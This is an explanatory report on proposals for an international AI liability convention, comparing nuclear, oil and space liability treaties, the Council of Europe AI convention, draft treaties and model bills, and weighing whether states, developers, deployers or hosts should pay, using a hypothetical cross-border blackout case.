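# Proposals for an international AI liability convention and the obstacles they face

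## What would an international AI liability convention do?

An international AI liability convention would be a treaty that sets out who must compensate people in one country for serious harm from an AI system developed or run in another. The states that join it, called Parties, would apply common rules on which harms are covered, who pays, where the money comes from and which courts hear claims. No such treaty exists. States have agreed similar treaties for nuclear accidents, oil spills from tankers and damage from space objects, and proposals for AI borrow from all three.

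Most AI law so far aims to prevent harm. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk and attaches duties to the riskier ones. Liability law applies after prevention has failed. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that scholars and regulators have given liability far less attention than prevention, especially when harm crosses borders.

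### The blackout case

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A trains a general-purpose AI model. A data centre in State B runs the model, and a firm in State C builds it into software that controls electricity grids. The software fails and blacks out State D, where 300 people die and losses reach 40 billion dollars.

The company in State A is a frontier developer, which means it trains the most capable general-purpose models. The company in State C is a deployer, which uses someone else's model in a product. State D suffers transboundary harm, which is harm in one state caused by an activity in another.

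### What liability law is for

Liability law has two main purposes. It compensates people for losses by shifting those losses to whoever is legally responsible. It also deters accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them.

To illustrate deterrence with hypothetical numbers, suppose the blackout has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 40 million dollars a year, before counting the deaths. A safeguard that halves the chance cuts that loss by 20 million a year, so it is worth buying for 10 million. A developer that would have to pay for the blackout will buy the safeguard, but one that expects never to face a claim will save the 10 million and leave State D with the risk.

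In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful, though the victim must still link the loss to the defendant's activity. Tran notes that reformers increasingly favour stricter rules for high-risk AI, because people outside a company can rarely show what went wrong inside an opaque system with many contributors.

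### Why national law struggles

Each of the four states in the blackout case has courts and some law of negligence, but a bereaved family in State D runs into trouble when it tries to use them.

The family could sue at home in State D. A court there might well take the case and apply its own law, because the law of the place where harm occurs often governs. But the court can enforce its judgment only against property within its reach. If the companies keep their money in States A, B and C, the family must ask courts there to enforce the judgment, and those courts follow their own rules on whether to honour foreign judgments. Suing in State A avoids that step, but the family would need foreign lawyers and face foreign rules of evidence, and the developer could blame the deployer. The deployer in State C may be an easier target, but it may have far less than 40 billion dollars.

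Tran offers two smaller examples. In one, a regional mayor in Australia considered suing the American company OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but it raised the questions of which court had authority and which country's law applied. In the other, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model from the American company Meta, and the chatbot gives wrong health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled.

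Neither example shows a court turning a victim away, because the mayor never brought the claim and the medical chatbot is hypothetical. For now, the case for a treaty rests on how AI supply chains are built, not on a record of failed lawsuits. Private insurance might also reduce the problem, because an insurer can pay a victim without anyone establishing which company was at fault. Tran accepts this but points out that compensation standards, court capacity and the maturity of insurance markets differ widely between states, so the same injury could bring a payment in one country and nothing in another.

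### Three meanings of "liable"

International lawyers separate three ideas that everyday speech runs together.

State responsibility is a state's duty to remedy its breach of international law. If State A had promised in a treaty to inspect large AI models and never did so, State D could invoke State A's responsibility for breaking the promise. State liability is a state's duty to pay for harm even where it broke no rule. State A would owe money simply because the model came from its territory. Operator liability falls on the company or other body that runs the harmful activity, and the victim claims against it, usually in a national court.

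The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, spent decades on these distinctions. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former Special Rapporteur (lead drafter) on the subject, recounts the work in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission had studied state responsibility since 1955. In 1978 it opened a separate topic because rules about wrongful acts do not cover lawful activities that cause serious damage abroad even when conducted with due care.

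The Commission was divided over who should pay in such a case. An earlier rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, began by proposing strict liability for states, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s, he had moved to dividing liability between the state, which would answer for failing to supervise with due diligence, and the operator, which would be liable for the harm itself without proof of wrongdoing.

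Developing countries also worried that a host government might have neither real control over a foreign-run plant nor the means to know its dangers. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant controlled and managed by Union Carbide, a company headquartered in the United States. State B in the blackout case is in much the same position as such a government, since it hosts the machines and may know little about the model on them.

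The International Law Commission completed draft articles on prevention in 2001 and draft principles on sharing losses in 2006. The UN General Assembly took note of both but did not adopt either as a treaty.

### The usual parts of a liability convention

The 1963 *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* is the clearest example of a liability convention with all the standard parts.

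A liability convention begins by defining the damage it covers. Under the nuclear conventions, death, injury and property damage from radioactive material count everywhere, while other losses count only as far as the law of the court hearing the case allows. A similar choice in an AI convention would decide whether much of the 40 billion dollars in the blackout case counts as damage. The owner of a factory in State D that stood idle for a week, with no machine broken, might have a large claim or none, depending on the definition.

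The operator of the nuclear installation is the named liable person. With narrow exceptions nobody else is liable, so a victim cannot sue the company that supplied the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling, and it spares victims from having to find out who in a long chain made the mistake. The operator's liability is "absolute", so victims need to prove only that a nuclear incident caused the damage, not that anyone was at fault. An exoneration clause frees the operator if the incident was directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection or, unless national law provides otherwise, to an exceptional natural disaster. An operator that has paid can recover the money only if a written contract provides for it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

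Channelling is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power, because a nuclear plant stands in one place and has one operator, whom the state designates. In the blackout case, the drafters would have to choose among the developer, the data centre operator and the deployer, or define how they share liability.

The third part covers limits on compensation and how it is funded. The state where the plant stands may cap the operator's liability for one incident, though not below a minimum set in the treaty. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and if that falls short, the state must make up the difference, up to the cap. A cap lets insurers price the risk, but victims of a very large accident must bear any losses above it.

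Finally, only the courts of the Party where the incident occurred may generally hear claims, and victims normally have ten years to bring them. All other Parties must recognise the final judgment and enforce it as if their own court had given it, without reopening the merits. They may refuse only for fraud, for an unfair hearing, or where the judgment offends their public policy or basic standards of justice. For a family in State D, this is the most valuable part of the bargain because it removes the need for a second lawsuit in State A. The jurisdiction rule is harder to apply to AI, because a nuclear incident usually has a location, whereas the blackout might have "occurred" in the data centre in State B or on the grid in State D.

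The oil treaties add a second layer of compensation. The shipowner is strictly liable for a tanker spill and must carry insurance, but can normally limit what it pays according to the ship's tonnage (IOPC Funds, 2025). Above that limit, the IOPC Funds, which are intergovernmental bodies, compensate victims with money from companies that receive oil by sea in member states (IOPC Funds, 2023).

Space law makes governments liable. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a launching state is absolutely liable, with no cap, for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government normally presents the claim through diplomatic channels. If talks don't settle the claim within a year, either side can call for a claims commission, whose award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

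Under the space model, State D would claim compensation from another government. Under the oil model, State D's citizens would claim first from a company and its insurer, then from a fund that the industry pays for.

### What exists today

No treaty sets compensation rules for AI. The European Union considered an AI Liability Directive for its own members but never adopted it. The closest international agreement is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024.

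The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

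The treaty's provisions on remedies are modest. Article 9 obliges each Party to have measures that ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions civil liability as one of several possible measures. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human-rights violations, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in keeping with the Party's own legal system. Parties must also ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented, that affected people can learn enough to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. The treaty does not specify who must pay, require insurance, set a cap or oblige one Party to enforce another's judgments. Parties settle disagreements about the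 treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means.

The treaty's reach over private companies is weaker still. Each Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a Party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. According to the explanatory report, this may not require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough. In the first declarations, Norway and the European Union committed to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

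*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the treaty negotiations from interviews. European Union officials wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only on government use of AI and on contractors working for government. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position, which largely won because negotiators preferred a looser treaty with more signatories to a stricter one with fewer.

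The treaty would therefore add little for the families in State D, even if all four states had ratified it. They would have to present the deaths as human-rights violations and rely on whatever remedies their own law already offered. The company in State A would owe them nothing under the treaty, which would probably not cover the idle factory either.

The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the Parties may consider supplements at their meetings, so they could in principle add a liability protocol to this convention. Its supporters would have to persuade governments that declined in 2024 to bind private AI companies to make those companies carry insurance and pay compensation.

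## What has been proposed so far?

No complete draft of an AI liability convention appears to exist. Scholars of compensation for cross-border AI harm have mostly proposed only general principles, and people who design AI treaties have concentrated on preventing disasters. A few treaty proposals leave room for liability rules, and one would have an international agency write them.

Some contributions only call for a treaty. More than 200 public figures have signed an appeal for international "red lines" on AI. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, the appeal might lead to a binding treaty but prescribes no concrete action. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed because technology executives themselves have warned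 about it.

### Tran's four categories of risk

Tran comes closest to discussing a liability convention, and begins by asking what kinds of harm cross borders. To answer this, Tran uses political scientist Louis Pauly's classification, which sorts risks by how complex they are and how long it takes to respond to them and compensate people.

- Low complexity, short horizon: the victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to count. Private insurers handle such risks well, and some already sell trial policies for losses from chatbot errors.
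- Low complexity, long horizon: a nuclear reactor accident has a clear source, but some of the harm appears only years later. Private insurers cover part of the loss, and a government often stands behind them.
- High complexity, short horizon: financial crises and attacks on critical infrastructure spread quickly, and governments tend to improvise. Tran's AI examples include errors in AI-assisted nuclear command systems.
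- High complexity, long horizon: environmental damage builds up slowly and has many causes. Tran compares it to the ecological cost of AI computing, the cultural influence of biased systems and the gradual loss of reliable information.

Tran argues that AI falls into more than one category because companies build many different products on the same general-purpose model. An error in that model can affect hospitals, banks and armies at once. The blackout case also falls into more than one category. State D can count the dead and estimate the lost output, as in an ordinary insurance claim, but a grid failure is also a fast-moving crisis.

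The classification matters for drafting because a nuclear-type convention needs an identifiable incident, identifiable victims and a measurable loss. The blackout could meet those conditions but the gradual loss of reliable information could not, so a convention covering all four categories would need more than one mechanism.

### Lessons from vaccines, nuclear power and finance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine-sharing programme Covax ran schemes that compensated people for vaccine injuries regardless of fault. The schemes reached conflict zones and countries with weak courts. They also eased manufacturers' fear of being sued in many countries at once, a fear that had threatened to slow production.

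Tran finds considerable scholarly support for compensating victims of AI on the same no-fault basis, but whether governments should fund the compensation is a harder question. Mass vaccination benefits the public, whereas private companies build most AI for profit, so a state-backed fund could make taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits. Companies might also take more risks if somebody else paid for the accidents. Tran sees a better case for public money where a government takes part in the risky activity, for example by deploying the system itself.

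Nuclear liability law offers a model for dividing the cost of compensation between private insurers and governments. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance and backed it with a federal guarantee. The Paris Convention of 1960, a nuclear liability treaty, and a supplementary agreement now provide compensation in three layers. According to Tran, private insurance provides at least 700 million euros, national cover at least 500 million and cover backed by several states at least 300 million. These minimums total 1.5 billion euros, a small fraction of the 40 billion dollars lost in the blackout case.

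Negotiators who copied this system for AI would first have to define an "AI incident" and decide how much cover each level of severity requires. High minimums could shut out poorer countries with weak insurance markets. If each state chose its own limit, as the Vienna Convention allows above a floor, victims in different countries would have unequal protection. States in the nuclear treaties also argued over whether a country with few or no reactors should help pay for accidents in countries with many. Tran expects a similar argument over AI, because some states build it on a huge scale and others only use it.

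Tran is most doubtful about channelling, which Germany and Austria contested when states drafted the Paris Convention. Critics complained that it could burden an operator beyond its means while sparing other companies that had been negligent. Nuclear operators tend to be large companies with substantial assets, but an AI deployer may be a start-up in a low-income country, and several companies may have contributed to the failure in ways that are hard to trace. Tran calls choosing one liable party "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

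That objection is more persuasive against channelling claims to deployers than against channelling them to frontier developers. Frontier developers are few and generally have far more money than the firms that build on their models. But a developer may have had little influence over how a deployer connected the model to a power grid.

Governments gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) powers to stabilise exchange rates and coordinate responses to crises. Tran takes this as evidence that states can cooperate when delay is obviously costly. But the IMF deals with governments and does not compensate people who lose their savings in a crash, so it is a poor model for compensating people harmed by AI.

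Tran ends with four mechanisms that might be applied to AI: strict liability, compensation funds, channelling and international risk pools. Strict liability could discourage innovation, and funds might run short or subsidise private profits. Channelling could place liability on a company that cannot pay, while risk pools would need cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) had already proposed a fund, because existing liability law struggles to assign responsibility for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

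Tran expects an effective system to combine all four mechanisms but does not design one, citing the high political and economic barriers to a binding agreement. Tran describes the paper as "conceptual and diagnostic rather than prescriptive", so it proposes no cap or court and does not choose who should pay. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the recommended combination includes "targeted" channelling and Tran considers it nearly impossible to choose the target.

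### Framework conventions

States could postpone these choices by agreeing a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims and creates institutions but leaves most detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, consider how one might work for AI. They favour a hybrid, with firm duties where states already agree and looser commitments elsewhere. Their suggestions include bans on some kinds of AI, safety standards, benefit-sharing, joint research, emergency response and monitoring, but not rules on liability or compensation.

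In a footnote, they mention a relevant precedent, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for shipments but left liability to a later protocol. An AI convention could do the same, although victims might wait a long time. The Kyoto Protocol came into force 11 years after the climate convention it supplements, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after that convention. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came into force only about four months after its parent convention.

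A state could also ratify the main treaty but refuse the protocol that makes its companies pay. To reduce delay, Villalobos and Maas suggest that the main treaty list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. States would then have to negotiate a liability protocol, but they could still decline to join it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention could serve as the parent treaty for a liability protocol. However, Villalobos and Maas note that states outside the group that negotiated it can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties, and that many of these states had little say in the text. The protocol could therefore leave out many of the countries where victims live.

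Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, go further towards liability rules. Their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines a framework convention and suggests nine topics for protocols, from access to AI to its military use. They include liability in their plan for a protocol on public safety, which they want states to negotiate first, but do not propose a separate protocol on compensation.

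The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by the danger they pose to the world. The lowest tier would need no common restrictions, and the second would require a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until better safeguards existed. States would have to enforce internationally agreed standards, and the paper lists "liability regimes" among the examples.

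Under one proposal, an international agency would develop a legal framework for the liability of compute providers (companies that supply computing power), AI developers and AI users. It would also recommend national laws. A separate international adjudicator would hear cases from places without adequate laws of their own.

In the blackout case, this framework could cover the data centre operator in State B, the developer in State A and the deployer in State C. The plan does not specify how they would divide the compensation, or whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe anything. The agency would write its rules "as required for ensuring safety from global AI risk", so it might decide that a blackout in one country was too small to cover. The adjudicator would pass its findings to a political council and recommend remedies or penalties. A family in State D would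 need more than a recommendation, such as a judgment that courts in other states had to enforce.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also discuss the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high threshold. The clause would spread the gains from AI rather than compensate accident victims, and a company could cause a serious accident long before its profits reached the threshold.

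### Draft treaties

Miotti (2023) drafted a full treaty of 14 articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty's main rule would ban AI systems whose development takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). States would regulate systems above 10²¹ operations. The treaty would come into force 60 days after a second state ratified it.

Under the draft, developers above the lower threshold would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. The draft creates no duty to compensate victims, even if those safeguards fail, and no fund or court for victims. States would settle disagreements about the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means.

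Suppose State A joined this treaty and then let a company train a model above the limit, and that model caused the blackout. State D could invoke State A's responsibility for the breach, but the families would have no claim of their own under the treaty. If the model fell below the limit and State A had regulated it properly, even State D would have no breach to rely on. The draft leaves states free to add regulations, so State A could still pass its own liability law.

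Victor Naumov and Andrey Neznamov, two lawyers at the international firm Dentons, proposed an earlier draft convention, which developed from a draft regulation on robotics that the firm prepared for Russia in 2016. Miriam McNabb reports in the drone news site DRONELIFE that its 42 rules cover subjects such as emergency "red buttons", confidentiality, robot identification and military use. The draft also defines a class of higher-risk robots and presumes that conscious interaction with AI is dangerous. A court could use such a presumption to justify strict liability, but McNabb does not mention any rule on who would compensate an injured person.

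Other drafters have started from human rights. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, at the Technical University of Munich, published the *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* after a summit in July 2024, drawing on more than 50 experts. Scholars at Stellenbosch University in South Africa helped develop it, and the university's Policy Innovation Lab describes it as a proposal for a UN convention. Globethics Foundation and Responsible AI Network – Africa (2026) support the draft in *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* as an answer to a patchwork of rules they see as Western-led. A general duty to provide remedies, like the one in the Council of Europe's convention, would not determine which company has to pay.

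*Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025), a proposal from Pakistan, starts from a problem close to Tran's: a state may be unable to hold a foreign AI developer responsible for harm on its territory. It proposes a treaty with general duties for every state and separate annexes for sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance. Richer and poorer states would carry different burdens. A Global AI Observatory would collect data on AI harms and review whether states comply.

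Ullah and Sohail want states to share standards on redress, but do not say what a victim would have to prove or who would pay. Their treaty would include a fund modelled on the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The money would help poorer states build their own AI capacity rather than compensate victims. The Observatory might be more useful to victims, since its records of earlier failures could help them show that a company knew about a danger.

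### How the proposals compare

The table sets these proposals beside the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, which answers every question in it.

| Proposal | Liable party | Fault or strict | Cap | Fund for victims | Court for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, for comparison | Nuclear operator | Strict | Yes, above a treaty minimum | Operator's insurance, then the state up to the cap | Generally the courts of the state where the incident occurred |
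| Tran | Not chosen | Strict liability as one element | None proposed | Pooled compensation, without a design | None proposed |
| Villalobos and Maas | None | Not addressed | None | None | None |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Compute providers, developers and users, with shares undecided | Left to an agency | None | None | International adjudicator where local law is inadequate |
| Miotti | None | Not addressed | None | None | None |
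| Ullah and Sohail | None | Not addressed | None | None, only capacity funding | None |

Few complete drafts of AI treaties exist, and drafts with working liability rules are much rarer. In an earlier review, Villalobos and Maas found that most proposals for international AI institutions lacked a detailed account of how the treaty itself would work. Their review predates the newest proposals, and the literature discussed here is in English, so it is weak evidence, particularly about drafts by Chinese scholars.

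National proposals can be much more specific. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering the injury, and companies could not force them into private arbitration or make them waive their rights. An attorney general could also seek civil penalties. Cristian Trout has also tried to turn principles into a concrete design, with a nuclear-style insurance scheme for AI.

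The model bill would also cancel contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. The Vienna Convention, by contrast, allows nuclear operators to make such contracts. In the blackout case, the model bill's rule could stop the developer from using its terms of service to shift its entire liability to the smaller company in State C.

Domestic drafters have an easier job because courts, rules of evidence and ways to collect a judgment already exist. The Future of Life Institute's domestic bill can add a new ground for claims and leave the rest of the law in place. Treaty drafters would have to get governments to agree on which courts hear claims, when other states must enforce the judgments and how much insurance to require of companies in rich and poor countries. But the domestic bill would help a family in State D only if State A enacted it and State A's courts accepted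 claims from abroad.

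## Should states or companies be liable?

A convention could make the developer's home state pay for the damage, or it could make a company pay. It could also make the company pay first and its state cover some or all of the rest. The choice determines whether a family in State D can sue for themselves or must rely on their government, and whether shareholders or taxpayers bear the loss.

### The home state pays

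An AI treaty modelled on the space convention would let State D claim compensation from State A even if State A had supervised the developer carefully. The space convention gives priority to a victim's state of nationality, so other governments could claim for any of their citizens who died while visiting State D. It does not cover nationals of the launching state, so the AI treaty would exclude a citizen of State A killed in the blackout.

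Drafters would have to decide which state is the AI equivalent of a launching state. In space law, a launching state is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states launch together, the victim's government can demand the whole sum from any of them. Under a similar rule, State B could owe 40 billion dollars because it hosts the data centre, and would have only a right to recover a share from State A. A treaty that named only the developer's home state would not make State B liable.

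The first argument for state liability is that governments can tax and borrow, so they can pay sums that would bankrupt a company. If State A had 100 million taxpayers, the blackout would cost each of them 400 dollars.

Governments decide whether dangerous activities go ahead. In the commentary to its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the International Law Commission describes a state's duty to authorise such activities in advance, assess their risks to other countries and monitor them as appropriate. A government would have a stronger reason to carry out these duties for AI models if it expected to pay for their failures. The case for state liability is strongest when the government runs or directs the laboratory, because the government then chooses the risks and receives the benefits.

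*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human-rights law already obliges states to address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on their territory. Under this duty, state responsibility arises only if a state fails to act, so a state that took proper precautions would owe nothing even if harm occurred.

The main objection, which Tran raises against state-backed funds, is that taxpayers would carry a private company's risk and the company would have less reason to be careful. State A could reduce the second problem by charging the company for the risk or recovering the money from it afterwards.

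Governments have rarely agreed to pay on these terms. The International Law Commission found that they had accepted state liability essentially only for activities in outer space. In 1989 Barbosa tried to limit liability to states that knew of the danger or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that they knew unless the evidence showed otherwise. Pemmaraju recounts that this did not meet the concerns of many developing countries. State B, which only hosts the machines, could make the same objection.

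Claims between governments also depend on diplomacy. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian agencies spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed just over 6 million, leaving out costs it would have had anyway. It presented the claim in March 1979, and talks began almost a year later, according to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without expressly acknowledging legal liability.

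That was the only time anyone had applied the convention's liability rules up to 2005, according to the International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. One settlement is weak evidence of what victims would usually receive. Cosmos 954 was also an easy case in two respects: the Soviet Union admitted owning the satellite, and Canada was claiming its own costs. The families in State D would depend on a government that might not want to quarrel with State A over their losses.

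### The operator pays

Under operator liability, the treaty names a company and the families sue it directly. Its insurers and shareholders bear the loss.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of that treaty, sets out why states chose this approach for nuclear power. The approach spared victims having to work out which company was at fault and placed liability on the company best able to keep the plant safe.

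The weakness of operator liability is that payments stop when the company runs out of money. Suppose the treaty makes the developer in State A liable, and the developer can raise 15 billion dollars from its insurance and assets. Victims of the blackout would receive 37.5 cents for each dollar they lost. If the treaty instead makes the deployer in State C liable, they might receive almost nothing, because a small software firm could be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court awards.

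Operator liability can also cover governments. The International Law Commission accepts that a state can be an operator, so a government laboratory could be liable on the same terms as a private one. This removes one of the better reasons for making states liable for every developer on their territory, though a state that deliberately directs an AI attack raises separate questions.

### The operator pays first, then the state

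The International Law Commission combined the two approaches in its non-binding 2006 principles. Under these, each state should make the operator "or, where appropriate, other person or entity" liable without proof of fault, and require it to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases, the state should also require an industry-wide fund. If these sources are not enough, the state of origin, where the hazardous activity takes place, should ensure that more money is available.

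In the blackout case, the developer would pay its 15 billion dollars and State A would be expected to help with the remaining 25 billion. The families would still have a direct claim against a company. State A's taxpayers would pay only after the developer had, and State A would have a reason to supervise the company.

The principles do not set the state's share or specify which state would pay for an AI accident. The state of origin could be the one where the model was trained, the one where it was run, or the one where software was sold to control power grids, depending on which of these counts as the hazardous activity. An AI convention would therefore need to specify which state is liable as well as which company.

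India's new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act, shows how limited a state's promise to pay can be. The Act caps the operator's liability at 30 billion rupees for the largest plants, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). The central government covers losses above that cap, up to a combined total of 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly 400 million dollars. That total would cover about 1 per cent of the losses in the blackout case.

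When the state starts paying also matters. If the developer had 15 billion dollars but the treaty capped its liability at 5 billion, State A might pay 10 billion that the developer could have afforded. This subsidy would weaken the developer's reason to prevent accidents. If State A paid only after the developer's insurance and assets ran out, the developer would lose as much as it would without state support.

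A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that rival AI companies share responsibility for one another's catastrophic failures, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. This could replace some of the state's share of liability or reduce how often the state had to pay.

### Who operates an AI system?

A nuclear power station has an obvious operator because one company typically holds the licence, runs the reactor and insures the site. In an AI supply chain, several companies, often in different countries, divide comparable roles.

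International law has no general definition of an operator, but the International Law Commission defines it as "any person in command or control of the activity" at the time of the incident. When the power failed in State D, the deployer's software was controlling the grid, and the user, the local electricity company, had chosen to rely on it. The developer may have finished training the model months earlier.

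That definition could lead to an odd result if the electricity company were the operator, because the families would have to sue a company in their own country and would have no claim under the treaty against the foreign ones. The Commission's commentary offers an argument for including the developer, because it treats an aircraft's owner as a possible operator if the owner kept the rights of navigation. A developer that provides its model over the internet likewise keeps the power to monitor, change or withdraw it.

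The table compares the four candidates in a typical case.

| Candidate | Control | Information | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Designs and trains the model, and can often change or withdraw it | Knows the model's training and test results, but perhaps not how customers use it | Usually high |
| Cloud host | Can cut off computing power, but does not design the model or product | Knows little about either | Often high |
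| Deployer | Chooses the use, the connections to other systems and many of the safeguards | Knows its own product, but cannot fully inspect the model | Often low |
| User | Decides when to rely on the system | Knows local conditions, but little about the model | Varies widely |

The developer is the strongest candidate for liability overall. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers have exclusive control over a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that many AI laboratories disclose too little about safety and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability. Making developers liable would place the loss on the companies that hold this information.

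The argument is weaker when the deployer created the danger. If the firm in State C removed a manual override, the developer might have had no way of preventing the blackout. A cloud host has even less influence. It can cut off a customer but may have no reason to suspect that one among thousands is about to cause an accident.

Treaty drafters can choose one company to hold liable even if no company is a perfect fit. At the 1969 conference on oil pollution, states considered making the shipowner, the cargo owner or both liable, and compromised on the shipowner. An AI convention could likewise make the developer liable by default, with the deployer as a fallback. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, takes a similar approach. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that deployers could be liable for misuse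 or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.

Under joint and several liability, no single company would have to be chosen as the liable one. Victims could collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this to the US Congress for harm involving AI systems, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another Future of Life Institute model bill, would authorise it across the AI supply chain. Victims would have more companies to sue, but a small deployer could face a claim for the entire 40 billion dollars.

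### A model bill that names the developer

Alex Tsalidis wrote the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill of July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, for American state legislatures.

The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and that develops, maintains or controls a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. Companies that control a developer's day-to-day decisions about training or release also count, but passive investors do not. The computing threshold is in square brackets so that legislatures can choose their own figure. A company that trained a dangerous model with less computing would not be strictly liable under the bill, however much harm the model caused.

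Harm is catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than 1 billion dollars of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or build up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Many separate medical errors could therefore reach it together.

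The blackout would qualify because 300 people died, but it might not qualify as disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill relies on a US definition limited to systems vital to the United States, and otherwise protects only assets vital to the enacting state. A blackout in State D that killed 60 people and damaged little property could therefore fall outside the bill.

Once the harm reaches the threshold, the developer is liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill classes frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for which the Future of Life Institute gives the examples of blasting and storing explosives. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, they are jointly and severally liable.

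The bill exempts independent deployers, cloud hosts, distributors and users from this strict liability. It leaves other claims intact, so a family could still sue a deployer for negligence. The bill therefore stops short of the Vienna Convention's full channelling of liability, whereas Trout's insurance scheme would make the developer exclusively liable.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would take the opposite approach by limiting lawsuits against AI developers over harm on a similar scale, including 100 deaths or serious injuries. To qualify for this protection, developers would have to show that they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

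### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards. The original developer cannot withdraw the copies or see how people use them, so it no longer has the control that made it the best candidate for operator. The people who modify the model have control, but they may be anonymous or unable to pay.

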